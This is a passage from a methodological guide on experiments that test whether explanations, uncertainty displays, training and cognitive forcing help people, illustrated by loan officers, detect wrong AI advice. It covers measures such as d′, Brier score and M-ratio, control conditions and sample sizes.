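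This method works only if the researchers know where the fault is, which is easiest when they planted it themselves. Many real errors have no fault to find, as when an applicant with a sound record later loses his job. The question can also change behaviour. If it appears only after a rejection, rejecting takes more work and people may accept more often, so accepted outputs need a question of similar length. If it appears after every case, people may start searching for faults they would not look for at work. Asking the question in a separate block at the end avoids this.

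An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. Raees and Papangelis credit Morrison and colleagues (2024) with adding this case to the usual measures. An officer who rejects good advice because of a real flaw in the explanation has detected an error but made a worse decision. Researchers should therefore ask about the advice and the explanation separately.

### Why ratings cannot replace behaviour

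In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, participants also gave ratings, for example of how much they trusted the AI or how useful they found it. Ratings are easy to collect, but they do not measure error detection. An officer may trust an AI highly because it usually agrees with her, or she may follow an AI she distrusts because her employer expects her to.

Ratings may also be only loosely related to what people do. Tsuchiya and Baba compared how often people switched to the AIs' answer with their ratings of how much pressure they felt and how intelligent the AIs were. Only 3 of the 18 correlations were significant, though each group had about 30 people, too few to detect a weak correlation.

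Some questionnaires ask about later decisions instead of the ones people have just made. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measured "intended reliance", people's stated willingness to use a system for later decisions, and distinguished it from accepting particular recommendations.

A single rating of trust cannot show whether someone doubted the right outputs, however accurate the questionnaire is. A useful tool might even lower trust by revealing errors that users had missed. Satisfaction can rise because a display is pleasant to use, and people who feel they understand a model may be mistaken. Testing people's understanding gives better evidence than asking them whether they understand, but in the income experiment by Papantonis and Belle, people who saw charts did better on questions about the model without clearly making better decisions.

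Ratings can still show that a tool is tiring, or that people disliked it enough to stop looking at it, which may explain why it had no effect.

### Choosing a primary outcome

A study that measures ten outcomes can easily find an improvement in one of them by chance, so researchers should name one primary outcome before they collect data. The best choice for testing error detection is the difference in d′ between people who get the advice with the tool and people who get the same advice without it. People can reduce over-reliance by rejecting advice indiscriminately, and they can raise final accuracy by accepting everything from an AI that is usually right, but neither habit raises d′. Measuring d′ also doesn't require participants to give their own answer before they see the advice.

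The main objection is that sensitivity can improve while decisions get worse. Suppose a third tool led the officer to reject 14 of the 20 wrong outputs and 20 of the 80 right ones. Her d′ would rise from 0.76 to 1.20, but her accuracy would fall from 78 to 74 per cent. She would be better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but would reject outputs far too readily. A bank deciding whether to buy the tool should therefore also require that final accuracy does not fall at the error rate it expects in practice.

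The case for using final accuracy as the primary outcome is stronger when the only question is whether to introduce a particular tool in a particular workplace. Even then, counting correct decisions may be too crude. If a bad loan costs the bank ten times what a good one earns, the loan officer should be more willing to reject advice to approve a loan than advice to decline one, and the bank should weight each mistake by its cost.

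Estimating a difference in d′ precisely also requires many wrong outputs, and the difference does not show why detection improved. A chart that taught the officer more about lending would raise her d′ even if she learned nothing about when the AI fails. Asking her to locate errors and testing her on new cases without the AI both give some indication of the reason.

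## Measuring calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

The loan officer's decisions show whether she rejects wrong advice, but not whether she knows when she is likely to be wrong. To find that out, researchers decide what she should rate, ask how confident she is in it, and compare her ratings with the results.

### Three things to be confident about

After reading an application, the officer can estimate how likely her own answer is to be right. Once she has seen the advice, she can also estimate how likely the AI and her final decision are to be right. A tool can improve one of these judgements and worsen another. Suppose she is right on 64 per cent of applications by herself but expects to be right on 70 per cent. Her bank gives her an AI that is right on 80 per cent and displays that figure. If she adopts its answers and is 80 per cent confident in them, her confidence in her final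 decisions will be accurate. But if the display also leads her to expect that she would be right on 76 per cent by herself, her overconfidence about her own answers doubles from 6 percentage points to 12.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, studied this kind of drift with 270 people who predicted incomes. Each person judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, and its stated confidence averaged almost the same. Participants alone were right about 64 per cent of the time. Their confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and was still closer to it than at the start when they worked alone again, although their accuracy didn't change. Outcome feedback weakened the drift. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, and among them,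 those closest to its confidence were the worst calibrated. Among the 25 who were overconfident and more confident than the AI, those closest to its confidence were the best calibrated.

When the AI acted as an adviser, people's average confidence moved closer to the AI's, from a difference of 7.9 points for their first answers to 3.0 points for their final ones.

The experiment had no group that worked through all 120 cases without the AI. Most people began with less confidence than the AI displayed, so any confidence they gained from practice would also have moved them closer to the AI's level. Researchers could separate the effect of practice from the AI's influence by randomly giving some people an equally accurate AI that displays lower confidence.

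### Two officers who are equally accurate

The simplest measure of calibration is the calibration bias:

*calibration bias = average confidence − share of answers that are right*

A positive bias means overconfidence. In a hypothetical example, two officers, Anna and Beth, are each right on 70 of 100 applications. Anna says "70 per cent" every time. Beth says "90 per cent" whenever she is right and "50 per cent" whenever she is wrong.

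| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 70% | 78% |
| Calibration bias | 0 | +8 points |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 22 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.082 |
| Miscalibration part of the Brier score | 0 | 0.082 |
| Resolution part (higher is better) | 0 | 0.21 |

Beth is worse calibrated than her bias suggests. She is underconfident by 10 points on the answers she gets right and overconfident by 50 on those she gets wrong, and these gaps partly cancel in her bias. Her ECE is 22 points because it averages the sizes of the gaps, regardless of direction.

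Beth nevertheless has the better (lower) Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Hers is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.082, and Anna's is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Beth's resolution lowers her score by more than her miscalibration raises it.

Beth is also the better judge of when to seek help. Suppose a senior colleague has time to review 30 applications and would be right on 90 per cent of any set. Anna has no reason to pick one application over another, so she can expect 49 right answers on the 70 she keeps and 27 from her colleague, for a total of 76. Beth hands over the 30 she rated at 50 per cent. She is right on all 70 of the others, and her colleague adds 27, for a total of 97. Beth's manager could also learn to treat her "50 per cent" as a warning. Relabelling Anna's ratings would not help, because they don't distinguish her right answers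 from her wrong ones.

No real officer separates her right answers from her wrong ones perfectly. If Beth did so on yes-or-no decisions, she could correct her mistakes by reversing every answer she rated at 50 per cent. The advantage doesn't require perfect separation, however. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* derives conditions under which a less accurate partner improves joint decisions because its confidence is more informative.

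Calibration matters more when someone compares the officer's confidence with the AI's. If the more confident partner decides each case, an officer who always says "95 per cent" will overrule the AI almost every time. Li and colleagues used this rule with one third of their participants. Among them, people with a higher ECE had less accurate joint decisions (a correlation of −0.43). The correlation was weaker, at −0.22, among participants who made the final decision themselves.

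### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Researchers can calculate the AUC for a person's confidence just as Li and Steyvers did for an AI's, and they call it the area under the type 2 ROC curve, or AUC2. A type 1 curve shows how well the officer separates good loans from bad ones. Anna's AUC2 is 0.5, the value for uninformative confidence, and Beth's is 1.

AUC2 depends heavily on how accurate people are. When a task is hard, many right answers are lucky guesses, and they feel much like wrong answers. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, an ideal person whose confidence makes full use of the evidence behind her decisions has an AUC2 of about 0.66 if she is right 69 per cent of the time and 0.80 if she is right 84 per cent of the time. An AI that made a person's final answers more accurate could therefore raise her AUC2 even if she became no better at monitoring herself.

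Meta-d′ is the first step towards correcting for this. Here d′ measures how well the officer tells good loans from bad ones, whereas in the analysis of reliance it measured how well she told wrong advice from right. *Knowing that you know that you know* explains that meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the officer's pattern of confidence ratings. Dividing it by her actual d′ gives the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means her confidence is as informative as that of an ideal observer with the same d′. If her d′ is 1.0 and her meta-d′ is 0.8, the ratio is 0.8, so her confidence is less informative than it could be, given how well she decides.

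Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested how well such corrections work by comparing 17 measures on six large datasets of two-choice visual judgements. From the hardest to the easiest condition, AUC2 rose by 2.29 standard deviations and meta-d′ by 2.47. The M-ratio, which divides meta-d′ by d′, fell by only 0.18. The difference, meta-d′ minus d′, overcorrected and fell by 0.58. *Measuring metacognitive performance* also found that the ratio depends less on accuracy than the difference does.

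Average confidence can distort these measures too. When Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more confident, AUC2 rose by about half a standard deviation and the M-ratio by about a quarter of one. *The future of metacognition research* describes AUC2 as free of this bias, which is true in theory.

The M-ratio has two weaknesses in studies of AI advice. It is unstable when people do little better than chance, so Rahnev recommends tasks on which they are right at least 69 per cent of the time. That rules out many existing experiments, including the income task. The M-ratio also compares confidence with the evidence behind the person's own decision. If the officer decides, then sees that the AI disagrees and lowers her confidence, her ratings contain information that her decision did not, so a high ratio partly reflects the AI. The M-ratio is therefore best suited to answers people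 give without advice. AUC2 is best suited to final answers, provided researchers also report accuracy.

Mixing easy and hard cases inflates most of these measures, and Rahnev advises using a single level of difficulty. This makes sense for a laboratory study of metacognition. But a bank wants its officers to know which applications are hard, and a test with only one level of difficulty would fail to measure part of the skill the bank cares about. Researchers can keep the mixture as long as everyone they compare sees the same cases.

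### How many cases each measure needs

The ranges below show how far one person's score is likely to differ from its true value by chance. They assume someone who is right 70 per cent of the time, with an AUC2 of 0.65. For the Brier score, they assume the person always reports 70 per cent confidence.

| Measure | If the task gets easier | With 20 cases | With 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration bias | Falls unless confidence rises too | ±20 points | ±9 points |
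| Brier score | Usually falls | ±0.08 | ±0.04 |
| AUC2 | Rises strongly | ±0.26 | ±0.11 |
| Meta-d′ | Rises strongly | Too few | Rahnev's minimum |
| M-ratio | Falls slightly | Too few | Rahnev's minimum |

Even 100 cases are too few for ranking individuals. Rahnev measured how closely people's M-ratios agreed across different days, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.23 with 100 cases and 0.42 with 400. He recommends at least 400 cases per person for studies of individual differences. Jussupow planned to use 150 diagnoses from CT scans to test whether doctors and medical students with better metacognition perform better with AI. By Rahnev's standard, that is enough to compare the same people with and without AI, but too few to tell which of them has better metacognition.

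Comparing groups is easier because much of the chance error averages out across people. With 50 people judging 20 cases each, chance variation in how many answers are right adds only about ±3 points of error to the group's average calibration bias.

The ECE is an exception because it counts any gap between confidence and accuracy as error, in either direction, so chance can only push up the score of a well-calibrated person. A perfectly calibrated person who spreads 20 answers evenly over five confidence levels from 55 to 95 per cent will still have an ECE of about 0.16 on average. Giving each person more cases lowers that average, whereas recruiting more participants does not.

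### Asking for confidence

For a decision with two options, the confidence scale usually runs from 50 per cent, a pure guess, to 100. After the advice, it should start at 0 if someone else may have chosen the final answer, because the officer may think that answer is probably wrong. Measuring calibration also requires ratings that are probabilities. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used a slider from −100 to 100, where the direction gave the answer and the distance from zero gave the confidence. A setting of 60 does not mean a 60 per cent chance of being right, so such ratings can show whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but not whether it is calibrated.

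Confidence ratings collected before the advice concern the person's own answer, while those collected afterwards concern the final one. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, collected both from people who predicted incomes. After people saw the advice, their average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.088. This may not reflect better self-knowledge, because the researchers had selected 20 cases on which the AI's average confidence was 75 per cent and it was right 15 times. Anyone who copied both its answers and its confidence would have had a calibration bias of zero. Many people came close to doing that. The 49 who had begun overconfident agreed with 88 per cent of the AI's answers and accepted 86 per cent of the wrong ones.

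People can estimate how many answers they got right overall instead of rating each case. This takes one question and suits a busy workplace, but a single estimate measures only bias, not sensitivity. It may also reflect how people see themselves more than how they performed. In Cau and Spano's experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of self-rated AI literacy was associated with a 5-point higher estimate of one's own accuracy, but not with significantly higher actual accuracy.

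Payment can encourage honest ratings. A scoring rule is proper if people expect to earn most by stating what they believe. Suppose the officer thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Under a simple rule, she earns her stated confidence in pence if she is right, and 100 minus that number if she is wrong. Stating 70 earns her 58p on average, but stating 100 earns her 70p, so the rule pays her to exaggerate. A rule based on the Brier score pays £1 × (1 − squared error):

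| Stated confidence | Expected payment if her true belief is 70% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 75p |
| 70% | 79p |
| 100% | 70p |

Reporting true confidence now pays best on average, though only slightly. A cautious person may prefer to state 50 per cent, which guarantees 75p. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out more generally that apparent over- or underconfidence can be the best response to the rewards people face. For example, an officer whose bank punishes confident mistakes has good reason to state less confidence than she feels.

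Li et al. and Takayanagi et al. paid bonuses for high accuracy, which gave people no financial reason to report their confidence honestly. Cau and Spano paid £1 for an expected calibration error below 0.05 in the first of their two studies. That rule can reward Anna, who gives the same rating every time, but would pay Beth nothing.

Asking people for their confidence may change their behaviour. A loan officer who has to rate her confidence in every decision may reconsider some of them, and loan officers don't get that prompt at work. All three experiments asked everyone for confidence on every case, so none can show whether this happened. Researchers can test for it by randomly excusing some participants from the ratings and comparing their accuracy and reliance with everyone else's.

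### Calibrating people before they use AI

If people misjudge themselves, researchers could try to correct this before the AI gives any advice. In their second study, Cau and Spano gave 159 people 20 practice cases. After each case, participants learned whether they had been right and whether the program rated them as overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. At the end, they saw charts of their average confidence and accuracy. They then judged 20 new cases, either without AI or with one of two forms of AI advice.

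The training did not seem to help people who then worked alone. These 53 people were right on 62.3 per cent of the practice cases and 60.4 per cent of the new ones, and 42 were classified as overconfident in practice and 44 afterwards. People with AI advice became more accurate, but Cau and Spano attribute the gain to the advice. Everyone received the training, so the study has no untrained group for comparison. If people improved early in the practice cases, the practice average would already include some of that improvement, and comparing it with the later score would understate their progress.

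The feedback may also have misled people about their calibration. The program labelled any confident wrong answer as overconfident and any hesitant right answer as underconfident. But a well-calibrated person should get about one in five answers wrong when they are 80 per cent confident, so calibration has to be judged over many answers.

Other training has had mixed results. Cau and Spano report that Ma and colleagues (2024) improved people's calibration by asking them to think again, having them bet on their answers, or giving them immediate feedback, but better calibration was not enough to make their reliance on AI appropriate. They also cite an experiment in which Martin and Mandel (2025) found that neither outcome feedback nor feedback based on a scoring rule reduced overconfidence.

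Takayanagi and colleagues have a different aim, which they call self-confidence shaping. They want to move people's confidence to whatever level leads to good decisions, even if it no longer matches their accuracy. In their experiment, 121 people predicted share prices. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 23 per cent of the time if they had been confident and 42 per cent if they had not.

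The researchers calculate from such differences that shaping could improve joint performance by nearly 50 per cent, but they did not test this with an intervention. Their calculation assumes perfect control over people's confidence, lowering it where the AI is right and raising it where the AI is wrong, which would require already knowing the right answers. It also assumes that changing people's confidence would change their decisions as much as decisions already differ between confident and hesitant answers. If shaping did work, the improvement might look like harm in a study that measured only calibration.

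### Changes that only look like better self-knowledge

Suppose every officer at a bank judges 70 per cent of applications correctly and always reports 70 per cent confidence. If the bank tests each officer on 20 applications, about 11 per cent of them will, by bad luck, get 11 or fewer right and appear overconfident by at least 15 points. If the bank sends these officers on a course and tests them again, they will be right 70 per cent of the time on average, and their overconfidence will seem to have disappeared even if the course had no effect. This is regression to the mean, and it affects any study that selects people for an extreme score. A control group selected by the same score but not sent on the course would show the same improvement.

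Regression to the mean can also mislead researchers when they haven't selected people. Li and colleagues argue that the AI did not simply make everyone more confident, because some people who began more confident than the AI became less confident, while some who began less confident than the AI became more confident. Regression to the mean would also produce some movement in both directions. The stronger evidence is that people ended up closer to the AI's confidence on average, which regression to the mean would not explain by itself.

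The Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which the least accurate people overestimate themselves most, can arise in the same way. If the bank ranks its identical officers by their scores on 20 applications, the bottom quarter will average about 57 per cent and the top quarter about 83. Since everyone said 70, the bottom quarter will look overconfident by 13 points and the top quarter underconfident by 13. This happens because the same score, high or low by luck, is used both to group each officer and to calculate her bias. Researchers can avoid this by ranking people on half of the cases and measuring bias on the other half. That removes the pattern in this example, but a real difference in self-knowledge would remain.

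Bias can also shrink because accuracy rises. If an officer always expects to be right on 75 per cent of applications, and the AI's advice raises her accuracy from 62 to 70 per cent, her overconfidence falls from 13 points to 5 even though her confidence has not changed. Reporting average confidence and accuracy separately shows which of them changed.

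## Choosing the comparison conditions

To separate the effects of explanations, uncertainty estimates and the advice itself, researchers need to assign people at random to five groups: no AI, advice alone, advice with an explanation, advice with an uncertainty estimate, and advice with both.

| Comparison | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|
| Advice alone against no AI | Effect of the advice |
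| Explanation against advice alone | Effect of the explanation |
| Uncertainty estimate against advice alone | Effect of the estimate |
| Both tools against the estimate only | What an explanation adds for people who already see the estimate |
| Both tools against the explanation only | What an estimate adds for people who already see the explanation |

If an explanation raises d′ by 0.1 for people who see no uncertainty estimate and by 0.3 for people who see one, the tools strengthen each other. If the gains are 0.1 and zero, the explanation is redundant once people see the estimate.

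People in the group without AI have no advice to reject, but researchers can still calculate a d′ for them by counting an answer as a rejection whenever it differs from the advice the other groups saw. This d′ shows how much of the other groups' d′ could come from knowledge of lending alone.

Many experiments lack one of these groups. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several kinds of explained advice with no AI, but had no group that saw advice alone. Mishra and colleagues had no group without AI, so they could not tell whether the advice itself helped. Neither Warren and colleagues nor Papantonis and Belle had a group with only an explanation.

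### Training as a second factor

Sass's proposal is to combine the tools with professional training, so a study of the tools alone does not test it. Researchers can randomly assign half of each group to a course on how the AI fails and the other half to a course of equal length on something unrelated, such as data protection. These invented d′ scores show why both halves matter:

| | Unrelated course | Course on AI errors |
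|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Advice with uncertainty estimate | 0.80 | 1.20 |

The estimate adds 0.10 for untrained officers and 0.40 for trained ones. Researchers who trained nobody might dismiss the estimate, while those who trained everybody, as Cau and Spano did, would not learn that its benefit depends on the course. Comparing only 0.70 with 1.20 would show that the estimate and the course work as a package, but not whether the bank could save money by buying just one of them.

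The combination may matter. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which prompting doctors at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about common errors in advance. A loan officer may likewise need an on-screen reminder of what she learned.

### Controls for other causes of a gain

Suppose that people with an explanation do better than people with advice alone. The content of the explanation may still not be the cause. Each of the following conditions isolates another possible cause:

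| Possible cause of the gain | Control condition | What the loan officer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, or the impression that the AI has worked hard | Explanation-shaped text without content | "The system compared this application with many others before giving its advice" |
| More time spent on the case | Delay of equal length | The advice, with the decision buttons locked for 15 seconds |
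| Lower confidence or more suspicion overall | General warning | "This system makes mistakes, so check its advice" |
| Added information | The same facts in another format | A list of the facts in the explanation, without their effect on the AI |
| A changed belief about how good the AI is | Stated overall accuracy | "This system was right on 80 of 100 past applications" |

A placebo explanation is text without content. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested one on 189 people who had to choose the best age for claiming a US state pension. In ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer afterwards, and some also got a real explanation or a placebo. In ten more cases without explanations, people who had received real explanations made smaller errors than those who had received placebos, but the two groups were equally satisfied. *Not All Explanations are Created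 Equal* (2025) reports the same pattern for chess puzzles.

A study with a placebo group still needs a group that gets advice alone. In the pension experiment, people given real explanations did not make significantly smaller errors than people given none (p = 0.07). Comparing real explanations only with placebos would not have shown this. Placebos can also affect reliance. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Pias and colleagues in which placebos strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier.

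A chart with random bars is a different kind of control, because it gives people false information instead of none. For an uncertainty display, the closest equivalent of a placebo is showing the same percentage on every case. If that percentage is the AI's overall accuracy, it also serves as the stated-accuracy control.

A delay has to come when people would otherwise be reading the tool's output. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), when people's trust was low, showing them an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds before the advice did not improve their decisions. When their trust was high, a forced ten-second pause after the advice improved both reliance and accuracy. If an explanation helps no more than such a pause, the bank could get the same benefit without buying the explanation.

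The general warning should mostly change how ready people are to reject advice, and leave d′ about the same. Researchers need to check that people believed the warning. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) reports that people performed better with a sham AI even after researchers told them to expect it to perform poorly. Some of the gain from advice over no AI may therefore also come from people's belief that they have help.

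To test whether a benefit comes from added information, researchers give both groups the same facts and vary only the presentation. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) did this with forecasts of a household's electricity use, asking language models to estimate the size of each forecast's error. They were right 41.7 per cent of the time when given the SHAP values and the forecasting model's accuracy scores as plain data, and 39.2 per cent of the time when also given a written explanation of that data. The difference was not significant. The experiment is a useful template, but it is weak evidence about people because the judges were language models.

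Stating the AI's accuracy matters because an explanation may simply make the AI look competent. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with over 1,100 people for *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* They found that participants' beliefs about how well people and AI perform a task affected whether they heeded the advice at all.

Three of these controls do not need separate groups. Researchers can tell everyone that the AI is right on 80 out of 100 applications and wrong on 20, which covers both the warning and the stated accuracy, and can set the same minimum time per case. Mishra and colleagues required at least 20 seconds for each car in every group. This requires fewer participants but slightly changes the question to whether the tool helps people who have already been warned and slowed down. People may still spend different amounts of time on each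 case, so researchers should also record how long they take.

### Advice at once, after a first answer, or unseen

Researchers also have to decide when people see the advice. The procedures measure different things:

| Procedure | What it can measure | Likely effect on thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown at once | Acceptance of right and wrong advice, d′, final accuracy | People may fix on the advice before forming a view |
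| First answer, then advice | The same, plus how often people switch | People have a view to compare with the advice, and to defend |
| Delegation without seeing the advice | Whether people know which cases to hand over | People think about the case and their own ability, not about the output |

Showing the advice immediately, as much workplace software does, can discourage doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who saw AI advice were less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. If loan officers can normally refer difficult cases to a colleague, they should have that option in every group of the experiment.

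Having people answer before they see the AI's advice gives researchers more to analyse, but it may make people less receptive to the advice. In a radiology experiment reported in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022), people who had to record a provisional decision first found the AI's advice less useful, although the extra step did not lengthen the task. People may also check an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, according to earlier work cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026).

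Some researchers check that participants read the explanations. Before participants gave their final answer, Tsuchiya and Baba asked them to select the features that each AI had highlighted. This shows what an explanation can do when people read it, but many people may not read explanations at work.

Delegation, the procedure in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, tests a different skill from judging advice. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied both delegation and advice in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using the same 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams. In one part of the game, a team could let an AI teammate answer for it or mute that teammate for the rest of the game. In the other part, the team agreed on a first answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer.

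In the delegation part, teams usually trusted the AI for too long. They muted it later than they would have with perfect foresight in 73 per cent of cases, although the teams that muted it too early did so by a wide margin. In the part with suggestions, teams more often trusted the AI too little. They missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to benefit from correct suggestions, while wrong suggestions misled them 1.7 per cent of the time.

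The two parts had different questions and scoring rules, so the procedure may not explain the whole difference. Still, it would be risky to infer from better delegation that people will catch more wrong advice. Gor and colleagues cite a review of 66 studies that found few had examined both.

### Cognitive forcing

Answering first is also a cognitive forcing function, a technique that interrupts people at the moment of decision to make them think harder. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such techniques in 2021. They asked 199 people to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and to replace it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

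| Result for finding the ingredient | No AI | Explained advice at once | Explained advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but did not raise overall accuracy. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that people rejected about 33 per cent of correct advice with forcing and 28 per cent without it. It also suggests that d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so forcing may have improved error detection as well as making people more wary. Even so, when the AI was wrong, people did much better if they had never seen its advice.

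Every group with forcing also saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether forcing works by getting people to read explanations, as Buçinca and colleagues intended, or whether it would work as well with advice alone. To find out, researchers would need groups with and without explanations, each with and without forcing.

Later results suggest that the form of the prompt matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. Asking people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work more demanding. People preferred being asked what would happen if a step changed. Using both prompts brought no further benefit. In their review, Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the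 methods that improved reliance, and common explanations and displays of uncertainty among those that had no effect.

A bank that wants to catch more errors should therefore compare its tool with both advice alone and a simple forcing prompt. However, people in the 2021 experiment found the forced designs more complex, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes a more radical alternative, in which the AI gives evidence for and against each option but recommends none. The loan officer would see the evidence for and against approving the loan and decide for herself. Researchers could add this as another condition, but they would have to compare it with the others on the accuracy of people's final decisions, because there is no recommendation to accept or reject.

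### The same people or different people

A study can assign each participant to one condition (a between-person comparison) or have each participant work under several (a within-person comparison). A within-person comparison needs fewer people because it compares each participant's results with her own, which removes differences in skill between participants. However, what people learn or feel in one condition can carry over to the next.

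Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 10 points, and participants who then lose it keep 6 of those points because they have learned what the AI overlooks. Half the participants start with the explanation and half without, and then they switch. Accuracy rises by 10 points when the second group gets the explanation but falls by only 4 when the first group loses it. The average difference is 7 points, so the study underestimates the explanation's benefit. Alternating the order does not solve this problem, but researchers can check for it by comparing the groups on the first block of cases alone, before anything could carry over.

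Buçinca and colleagues had each person complete two blocks, each under a different condition. Their statistical model accounted for repeated answers from the same person, but that does not remove carry-over from the first condition to the second.

People who see the same case several times may improve because they have more time to think about it. In Chen, Luo and Sra's *Engaging with AI* (2025), 108 people answered each of 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes three times, always in the same order: alone, then with the AI's advice, and finally with one of six forms of support, such as an explanation or the AI's confidence. A group that saw only the advice on both the second and third attempts would have shown how much of any improvement on the third attempt came from the extra time.

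Different training conditions always need different participants, because people can't unlearn a course. The safest design for the whole study is to give each person one course and one display, and to show everyone both right and wrong advice. Every participant then contributes to both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate used to calculate d′.

### A full design and how to reduce it

In a complete design for the loan officers, everyone passes the same entry test, judges the same applications, and spends at least 20 seconds on each. Those with AI see its advice immediately and know it is right on 80 applications in 100. The numbers identify the groups.

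| What the officer sees | Unrelated course | Course on AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | – |
| Advice alone | 2 | 3 |
| Advice with explanation | 4 | 5 |
| Advice with uncertainty estimate | 6 | 7 |
| Advice with both | 8 | 9 |
| Advice with placebo explanation | – | 10 |
| Advice with the same facts as a list | – | 11 |

The last two controls are in the trained column because Sass's proposal predicts the largest benefit there. Groups 2 to 9 use participants efficiently because each officer contributes to several comparisons. For example, researchers can estimate the average effect of the explanation by comparing everyone who saw one with everyone who did not. With 60 people in each of four groups, Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect an average effect as small as 3.7 points by pooling groups in this way, but only effects of 5.9 points or more by comparing two single groups.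 Testing whether training changes a tool's effect takes more people than estimating the average effect.

Few banks could recruit enough officers for eleven groups. Researchers can first drop the group without AI, because a small pilot can show how well officers decide alone. The placebo and the list of facts matter only if the explanation appears to help, so researchers can leave them for a second experiment that repeats the groups with advice alone and with the explanation. If there are still too many groups, they can drop whichever tool did worse in the checks on past cases.

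| Groups left | Conditions to keep | Question the study can still answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Groups 2 to 9 | Does each tool help, do they help more together, and does training matter? |
| 4 | Advice alone and advice with one tool, each with both courses | Does this tool help, and does it help more after training? |
| 3 | Advice alone, advice with explanation, and placebo, all trained | Does the content of the explanation help trained officers? |
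| 2 | Advice alone and advice with one tool, both trained | Does this tool help trained officers? |

Every version of the study includes a condition in which officers receive the AI's advice alone. Comparing trained officers who have the tool with untrained officers who have no AI would probably give a larger difference, but it would combine the effects of the tool, the advice and the training.

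## Choosing cases, participants and sample size

Any comparison between people with and without a tool depends on how they handle wrong advice, so the test needs enough cases where the advice is wrong and people could realistically notice.

### Establishing the right answer

Researchers need to know the right answer to each case from a source other than the AI. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, used 50 mammograms with biopsy-confirmed cancers and 50 from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years. Experts can provide the answer if no later event or better test can settle it. Three specialists did this for the images of white blood cells in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, avoided the problem by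 inventing block-shaped creatures that count as ill if they have at least two of a set of symptoms.

A bank can see whether applicants repaid only if it lent to them, so its past loans can't show whether "decline" was wrong for the applicants it turned away.

Mistakes in the answer key matter more as the AI improves. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 applications, all of which the AI gets right. If the AI makes 200 real errors, it will appear to make 220, and only 20 of those will be mistakes in the key. If it makes only 20 real errors, it will appear to make 40, and half of those will be mistakes in the key. Officers who accept the AI's correct advice in those cases will seem to over-rely on it. Experts should recheck every case where the AI and the key disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

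### Difficulty for people and for the AI

In a pilot, researchers can have a separate group decide each case without advice, and run the AI on the same cases. This gives four kinds of case:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most people right | Shows whether people reject good advice needlessly | Shows whether people give up right answers |
| Most people wrong | Shows whether people accept help | Shows whether the tool reveals errors that people would miss alone |

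A study needs both easy and hard cases for people, and the AI must be right on some of each and wrong on others. If the AI fails only on easy cases, people can catch its errors without explanations or uncertainty estimates. If it fails only on hard ones, they can do well by rejecting its advice whenever a case feels hard. The loan study in *Knowing (Not) to Know* sorted cases only by how hard they were for people.

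The mix can also affect trust. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people thought a model was less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy. All groups should therefore see the same mix. A small pilot can sort cases by difficulty only roughly. If half of all people would get a case right, the share who get it right in a pilot of 20 could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent because of sampling variation.

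### Natural and seeded errors

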